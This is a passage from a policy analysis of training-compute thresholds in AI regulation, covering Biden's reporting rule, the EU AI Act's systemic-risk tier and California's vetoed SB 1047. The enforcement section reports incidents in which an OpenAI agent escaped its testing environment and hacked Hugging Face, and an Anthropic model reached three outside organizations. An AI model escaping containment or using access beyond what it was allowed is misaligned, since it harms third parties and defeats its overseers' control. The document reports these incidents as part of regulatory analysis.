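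The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey recurring. A company would have emailed the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. In the announcement (BIS, 2024), Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, described the rule's purpose as understanding the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

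BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 a year, while a single training run above the threshold costs at least $120 million. If only five companies reported, each would spend $200,000 a year. These reporting costs would not keep out a company that could afford the training run.

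BIS certified on similar grounds that the rule would have no significant effect on small entities. Its reasoning had a gap, because the size standard it cited counts any business with annual revenue of $47 million or less as small, which would include a well-funded startup with no customers. The error would have cost such a startup very little.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data, came out the following month. As far as the public record shows, no company released a model above the general threshold while the order was in force. Officials could have learned about such models through the order only because it also covered planned training.

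The revocation removed the mandate for the proposed rule but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could require the reports again without new legislation. In June 2026, Trump issued an order that expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models but, like Biden's, does not require licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's.

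### The case for counting operations

The idea of a fixed training compute threshold lasted longer than the order, and other legislators borrowed it. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California included one in a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. Whether they were right to do so depends on how well training compute predicts danger.

Pistillo and Van Arsdale give six reasons for using training compute as a trigger. One is that models trained with more compute generally perform better, and better models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. The others are practical. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of compute, and the amount can be measured objectively. A developer can estimate it before training, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Finally, because large amounts are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies, universities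 and individual researchers.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the article, had made much the same argument with Leonie Koessler in 2024, treating training compute as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely. The measure had support in industry too. Pistillo and colleagues quote a 2023 Microsoft policy paper that called a compute threshold possibly the best option available at the time.

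The link between compute and performance rests on scaling laws. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, its average prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add data and compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this regularity let companies forecast the value of a larger model before they paid for it. It also let regulators estimate roughly how big an advance was coming and concentrate on the few companies able to make it. But a lower prediction error doesn't show which abilities a model will have, so compute is a much weaker predictor of any particular dangerous skill than of prediction error.

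Even the practical advantages of a compute threshold depend on careful drafting. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which a developer could count as one operation or two. BIS specified two in its proposed rule, because a company that counted one would have reported half as much compute for the same training run.

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, published a case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. A compute threshold also leaves out what happens after training, when people find new ways to use a model. The 2023 order supports part of her argument. It set a separate threshold for biological models at a thousandth of the general one, which implies that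 the subject of the training data can matter more than the amount of computation.

Pistillo and colleagues agree that compute measures risk imprecisely, but they want governments to treat the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, with a way to update it. Hooker's objection undermines this use only if dangerous models fall below the threshold, where they would get no scrutiny. Catching some harmless models does little damage as long as the duties are light. Developers have at least five ways to make a model dangerous while staying under 10^26 operations.

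### The same ability for fewer operations

Better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, a point Narayanan and Kapoor made in arguing against licensing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of between a threefold and a sixtyfold reduction each year. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

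If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years. The table applies this formula and holds chip prices constant.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Chip rental after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.4 million to $21 million |
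| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.6 million to $2.6 million |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $560 to $2,600 |

At threefold annual improvement, a capability that at first requires a model above the order's threshold would be available below the European threshold of 10^25 a little over two years later. At sixfold, it would take about 15 months. The bottom row, a rate of 60, is hard to believe as a forecast because it implies that anyone could reproduce a frontier model for the price of a laptop within three years. That rate may describe progress on a particular test over a short period, but nobody has shown that it can last. Even the slowest rate in the table would make a threshold set today a poor guide to danger by the end of the decade.

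Developers can also save operations through distillation. They have a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, then train a smaller model, the student, on the answers. The student gains much of the teacher's skill without repeating the computation that produced it. Training a student of Falcon's size on as many tokens as Falcon would take about 1/400 of the order's threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 operations.

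BIS's proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Read literally, that definition would leave out the compute used to train the teacher and generate its answers. A legislator could add the teacher's operations to the student's total, but then a small company that tuned its own model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would exceed the threshold. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a newcomer to catch up, so counting the teacher's compute would close a route into the market.

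Distillation still leaves regulators some warning. A student model mostly inherits its teacher's capabilities, so a dangerous capability would usually appear first in a large model above the threshold. The 2023 order would have required developers to report the teacher to the government but not the students, which might be more numerous and built by less careful developers.

### Ability added after pretraining

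The scaling laws that made compute a good predictor describe pretraining. Since late 2024, much of developers' progress has come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Caputo argued in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching a limit because good text was running out. He cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock, while leading models already used around 15 trillion. He acknowledged that other researchers disagreed, and spending on training has kept rising.

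Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI gained more from adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than from pretraining a larger one. It expected the reversal to be temporary, because later models would need more compute again as reinforcement learning was scaled up.

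Drafting can solve part of this problem. BIS's definition of training expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers would have had to count both. Caputo doubted that the European law, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training, clearly covered them. But even a complete count treats every operation alike. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more ability than one spent on pretraining, two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

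Computation after training is harder to deal with. A model can answer at once, or it can work through a long chain of reasoning, try several approaches and compare the results. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a piece of software in 5% of its attempts, and the user can test each one. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. A user who can run 100 attempts therefore has a far more dangerous tool than a user who can run only one, even though the model and its training compute are the same.

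Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computation when it answers. He offers these figures as an illustration, not a measurement. None of the compute thresholds he surveys applies any duty to the computation a model does when answering. Software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to work through a task in steps similarly reduces the training computation needed for a capability.

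Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a great deal of computation per answer, they might be possible only in large data centers, which governments could monitor. But he adds that while a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

### Training over many sites

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centers. This does not change the total compute, so Biden's order would still have required the developer to report a run above 10^26 operations. But dividing the run makes it harder for the government to notice a developer that doesn't report.

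The cluster threshold was the order's main check on such a developer, but it applied only to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". An owner with 60% of the threshold capacity at each of two sites would exceed the threshold in total, but neither site would qualify. BIS apparently noticed this problem, since its proposed rule dropped the single-site condition, though it also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

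Even a single cluster at half the threshold speed, running at 15% to 35% utilization, would perform 10^26 operations in about two to five months, so an official who relied on the cluster reports could have missed the training run.

Barnett suggests that if dangerous models could be trained on many small clusters, governments could monitor smaller clusters, limit the memory of unmonitored machines, ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training. He is planning for a ban on training above a certain size, under which a single hidden run could be a disaster. Occasional evasion of a reporting duty is less serious. A licensing system would be closer to the ban, because a developer that was refused a license would have a strong reason to hide its training.

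### Who falls above the threshold as it ages

A fixed threshold misses some dangerous models and covers a growing number of ordinary ones. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from around 30 to over 200 in three years, nearly doubling every year. The number of companies will grow more slowly, since one company may train several models, but it will probably still exceed 15, the upper estimate BIS gave in 2024.

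As compute prices fall, smaller companies cross the threshold. If, for illustration, the rental cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $41 million and $192 million after three years. MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year, might then cross the threshold with a model that nobody considered to be at the frontier.

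In 2029, one developer might train a routine customer-service model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations because chips are cheap and it has plenty of data. If efficiency improves threefold a year, another could use the best methods available to train a model with 4 × 10^24 operations that can do whatever the most capable models of 2026 could do, including anything dangerous. Only the first developer would have duties under a threshold of 10^26 operations.

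Caputo expects the market to change for the same reasons. If a model's ability depends less on huge pretraining runs, many more companies will be able to build frontier models. This would lower the industry's largest barrier to entry, the cost of training, but regulators would also have to oversee smaller developers to address the danger.

### Moving the threshold

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, but gave no principle for deciding whether to raise or lower them. BIS told small businesses in its proposed rule that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", which would mean raising the threshold as more companies approached it. Barnett, by contrast, writes that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train a dangerous model below it.

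An agency that collects reports therefore faces the same choice as a licensing authority, and companies close to either side of the threshold would pressure it. The largest developers might prefer a lower threshold that gave their challengers the same duties, while the challengers would want a higher one. Several legislatures have since added tests based on a company's revenue or spending, partly to avoid relying on a single number.

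How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the duty it triggers. If BIS had lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 4 × 10^24 operations, a run at the new threshold would have cost roughly $5 million to $22 million in chip rental, and reporting at $67,000 a year would have added between 0.3% and 1.4%. A small developer could pay that, but a six-month wait for a license could cost it tens of millions of dollars. A government that only requires reports can therefore set its threshold low, and keep lowering it as methods improve, without driving many companies out. If it requires licenses, it has to set the threshold high to spare entrants, so dangerous models will fall below it sooner.

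## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. Because the Act is a statute, a new leader can't revoke it on the first day in office. It applies directly in every EU country. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces them through its AI Office and has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

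### Which models count

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers and defines the lower one without a number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough threshold, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. It raised the number because the models that had justified the lower one came from academic groups and research nonprofits.

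The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The rental costs in the table again use Denain and Wu's figures.

| Tier | Training compute | Chip rental | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations | $120,000 to $560,000 | Keep technical documents for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
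| Model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | $12 million to $56 million | All of the above, and also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft and attack |

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that adds to a model's abilities before release. Caputo questioned whether reinforcement learning counts, and under the Commission's approach it does, because it adjusts a model's parameters. Failed experiments and safety tests don't count. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

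The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation from the student's total, but the developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers unless those answers are publicly accessible. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of answers for a student the size of Falcon. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the answers requires 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the student requires another 2.4 × 10^23. The total is about a tenth of the threshold, so the Commission has left distillation open to newcomers, and most students will stay in the lower tier.

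### Notice, rebuttal and designation

A developer has to estimate the total computing power it will use before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated the figure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the law's reasoning, which is that companies reserve computing power well in advance and so know early how much a run will use. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may actually use slightly more than 10^25.

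When a developer notifies the European Commission of a model, it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier. It has to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission will consider test scores and forecasts but not safeguards, since in its view a risky model with safeguards still poses the risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, its duties continue in the meantime, and the guidelines set no deadline for an answer. The developer of a routine customer-service model that crossed the threshold only because chips had become cheap would have a good case, but it would still need staff who can make that case.

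The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and reach. It treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. An incumbent with a large sales force will reach that number long before a newcomer.

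DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, shows why the Commission might need the power to designate models below the threshold. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported test scores close to those of the best American models of the time. But a designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer, and by then people may have downloaded an open-weight model thousands of times.

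### Moving the threshold

Unlike Biden's order, the Act gives a principle for changing its threshold. Recital 111 calls for adjustments over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend the threshold when that is necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Because the Act defines the upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, this suggests that the threshold should rise as those models advance.

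A rising threshold helps entrants but weakens safety oversight, because models as dangerous as today's would drop into the lower tier. The Commission could put such a model in the upper tier only by arguing that its capabilities or impact still match those of the leading models.

As far as the public record shows, the threshold had not changed by the end of the period covered here. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates those amendments, still lists the threshold as 10^25 operations.

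### No license, but a power to recall

A developer doesn't need permission to train a model of any size or to release it in the EU. It sends the Commission its notice, and the Commission has no power to refuse. In particular cases, the Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the tests can take place before release. In the terms used earlier, the Act combines reporting duties with a power to issue emergency orders.

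The Act does not require a license, so entrants avoid the delay and risk of refusal that come with one. A recall remains possible, but the Commission would have to make a case against that particular model. In practice the difference from licensing may be a little smaller, because the AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" during training. A company that wants good relations with its regulator may be reluctant to release a model while officials are still asking questions about it.

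The maximum fine is larger relative to turnover for small companies. It is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for any company with a turnover of up to €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of a year's turnover. The Commission sets the amount in each case and may well choose a much lower one.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

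Most newcomers start from an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cut-off for a model in the upper tier is a third of 10^25. Renting chips for that much training costs between $4 million and $19 million, and the Commission expects that few modifications will be that large for now.

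A company whose modification of an upper-tier model passes the cut-off takes on all the upper-tier duties, including notification. If the model is in the lower tier, the company's duties cover only the modification. The rule has an odd result because the cut-off rises with the computation used to train the original model. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a developer with systemic-risk duties, while one that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^26 does not, although it starts with a stronger model and changes it more.

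### The Code of Practice

The Act states the upper-tier duties in a few lines. Independent experts wrote detailed steps for meeting them in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers in the upper tier.

Under that chapter, a company first writes a framework that sets out which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. For each model it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, normally using independent evaluators as well as its own staff, adds safeguards, and secures the parameters against criminals and insiders. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office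 a report on these steps. It must report serious incidents after release within days, for example within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas an official would decide under a licensing system.

The Code lets small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 employees, comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for help with testing, but it is vague about what they may leave out. Two provisions that do not depend on size probably matter more to a newcomer. A developer can skip the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, which frees most companies that are catching up from an expensive duty. The Code also requires less testing of a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, provided the developer knows that earlier model in detail,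 which favors companies with an earlier model of their own.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, adds that X signed only the safety chapter and that Meta refused to sign. Meta complained in July 2025 of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. A company that refuses has the same duties under the Act, but has to show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It should also expect more questions from the AI Office. The European Commission may count adherence to the Code in a company's favor when it sets a fine. Large companies can more easily afford the extra legal work of refusing, so the Code is less voluntary for small ones.

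### Open-weight developers above the threshold

In the lower tier, the developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to keep documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A model doesn't qualify if its license forbids commercial use or requires very large users to ask for separate terms, or if people can use it only through the developer's own paid service.

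The exemptions for open models end above 10^25 operations or after a designation. The developer then has the same duties as OpenAI, including the duty to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It can test the model before release like any other developer, but afterwards it can't monitor what people do with their copies, restore safeguards that someone has removed by training, or recall the model. The Act doesn't forbid open release, but a developer that takes the duty seriously has to be confident about a model's risks before it publishes the parameters. Howard's objection to licensing therefore applies here in a weaker form, since the developer makes the judgment and the Commission can punish it for a bad one.

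### Who is covered, and what it costs them

The Commission's safety duties apply to a small group of companies. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, but they came from far fewer companies because the leaders had each trained several. The group will grow quickly if the threshold stays the same, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spend enough on computing in a year to pay for a training run of that size.

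Good public estimates of what the upper-tier duties cost are hard to find. The most often quoted figures date from 2021, before legislators added rules for general-purpose models. They concern high-risk uses and can't be applied to a company that trains large models. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, forecast that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the policy institute CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this greatly overstated the burden.

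The earlier estimate may be too high. It assumed a $20 million bill, which would add 8% to 18% to the compute spending of a developer with one model at 10^25 operations. If a team of ten and an outside evaluation were enough, the bill would be perhaps $3 million a year and would add only 1% to 3%, which wouldn't keep many companies out. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between the two estimates.

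One rule in the Act would count as a barrier in Stigler's sense. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, while newer models had to comply from the start. Old models lose their value fast, but the delay could still matter because the European Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same main training run as one model. An incumbent could keep improving a model from before the cut-off with reinforcement learning and argue that the delay covers each new version. To offset this, the Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before the cut-off, but it did not say what that would involve.

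Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the main European challenger. Epoch AI estimated that training its Mistral Large 2 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts the company in the same tier of the Act as OpenAI despite its much smaller budget. In early July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European business leaders in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, and a week later Mistral announced that it would sign the Code. Its objections may have been sincere, but it evidently judged the duties manageable, and a reputation for compliance may help it sell to European governments and banks.

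Critics of the Act's effect on competition usually address the whole law. Thibault Schrepel, a competition-law scholar at VU Amsterdam, argued in *Decoding the AI Act* (2023) that the Act would become a pillar of competition law, and he suggested ways to make it friendlier to competition. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness cited the compute threshold as an example of rules that hold back technology companies, noting that some leading models had already passed it. Economists have measured such effects after the EU's 2018 privacy law, but the threshold is too new for comparable work.

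The Commission responds that clear rules help innovators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, defends the Act as a source of legal certainty, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports her argument that regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. The threshold is clear enough for a startup to calculate years ahead whether it will cross it. The duties are less certain because they depend on what the AI Office considers adequate testing, and a company with staff in Brussels will learn that sooner.

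### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

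The larger batch of letters concerned copyright and transparency, not the safety duties that apply above 10^25 operations. Some recipients may be small companies that did not expect to hear from the Commission. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they include Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

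The safety questions followed incidents over the summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and a recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

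Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Under the guidelines, a developer "places a model on the market" when it first supplies the model for use in the EU, which may exclude an agent still being tested inside a company. Yet the Commission holds that a model's life begins with its main training run, and it counts cyberattacks among the serious incidents that developers must report. If a court read the Act narrowly, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without being subject to most of the Act's duties. A license to train would close that gap, but so would an amendment extending the existing duties to internal use.

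Before August, several civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would also be sensible for competition, since the burden would fall on the firms best able to comply. By October the Commission faced criticism for the pace and staffing of enforcement. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and no fine, recall or finding of breach had become public by early December.

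### Whether the duties changed anyone's safety practice

The evidence that the EU's rules have changed how leading developers behave is weak. The best possible example is Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the guidance on systemic risk recommends staged access. But Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse and the need to give defenders time, reasons that applied worldwide. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so the Code mostly describes work they had already begun, while a new developer has to start from nothing.

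Other facts point to a limited effect. The Hugging Face attack came almost a year after the duties started to apply, though before the Commission could fine anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and for a waiver of competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of this was already law in Europe from August 2025. If she is right, outside evaluation was still not routine enough after a year of legal duty for a leading developer to take it for granted. And when the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies, they had not published a summary of their training data, one of the cheapest duties in the Act to meet, although some may have been relying on the delay for older models.

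## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the state laws that followed

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2024, but California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, at the end of August. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Biden's order had required developers to report their test results. SB 1047 would also have made them responsible for preventing disasters, with courts judging whether they had taken enough care. The states that legislated afterwards chose much lighter duties and, for the most part, a different way of deciding which developers have them.

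### What SB 1047 required

Under the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average cloud prices when training began. Because the test used market prices, a company could not have avoided it by owning its chips.

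A training run of 10^26 operations already costs at least $120 million, so the cost test would have excluded hardly anyone at first. It was meant for later years, when falling chip prices could bring such a run below $100 million and free the company from the bill's duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that Wiener's side added the test to answer perhaps the most common criticism of the bill, that cheaper computing would bring more and more ordinary models under it.

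From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, as Inside Global Tech points out. At Denain and Wu's prices, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold below that range to reach efficient new models, the cost threshold would still have exempted them. The amendment that protected entrants therefore also left the agency no way to cover dangerous models that cost less than $100 million to train.

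The bill had a separate test for companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model, which means training it further on new data. Such a company would itself have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much computing costs $36 million to $168 million at current prices, so very few companies would have qualified.

Most of the bill's duties for developers applied before training began. The bill required them to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and switching off every copy under their control. It also required them to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with trade secrets removed, and send it to the state attorney general. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for dangerous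 abilities and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything but training and testing.

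After release, the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and send a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. From January 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's binding audit rules were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have worked without them.

SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because no official had to approve the protocol, the training run or the release. The attorney general could sue for damages or for an order stopping a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a run that used $120 million of computing, the maximum penalties would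 be $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one. Because the maximum grew with the cost of the run, it was easier on smaller developers than the EU's maximum fine, which is never below €15 million.

### Which objections the text supports

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and many open-source developers. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead and warned that engineers would leave California. Investors said the bill would stifle startups, and open-source developers said it would make them responsible for what others did with their models. According to CIO Dive, Wiener said he had refined the bill with Anthropic and open-source advocates. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted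 in West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024).

Some critics were arguing against earlier versions of the bill. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the law. The final text instead had a nine-member board, whose members could have no financial interest in a company the board regulated.

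The final text gives little support to the claim about startups. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, apart from some whistleblower protections, unless they rented out a very large computing cluster. The bill also called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to computing power, but only if the legislature funded it.

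But the bill exempted companies based on how little they spent, so a two-year-old company that raised enough money for a $150 million training run would have needed a protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit before it had earned anything. The company could probably have borne that burden, since by the proportions given earlier, $20 million in compliance costs would add between 1% and 3% to its spending on research and development compute.

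Under the bill's text, the shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported. The text therefore does not support opponents' claim that the requirement was a "kill switch" that no open-weight developer could provide. A related but less-noticed provision required companies that rent out large clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that customer down. For a newcomer, that company might be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also its competitors. Cloud companies can already cut off a customer, so the bill would have added little to their power in practice.

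Open-source developers had a stronger objection about liability. The duty of reasonable care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, no matter who held them. Supporters of the bill reply in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. That conclusion is harder for an open-weight developer to reach, because anyone can download the model and train its safeguards out.

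The bill's wording left the extent of this liability unclear. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that open-source developers worried about most. But the protocol also had to describe how the company's tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court could have read the bill either way, and a company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to plan for the reading that made it liable. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models in response, startups that build on those models would have lost a free starting point, even though the bill placed no duty on the startups.

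Critics also called the standard of care vague. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers may already owe something like it. The factors a court would have considered are more troubling for competition. One was how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have given each company a reason to keep up with the others on safety. It would also have let the companies with the largest safety teams define what counts as reasonable, making their own procedures a condition of entry for others.

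### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He did not adopt the investors' argument about startups.

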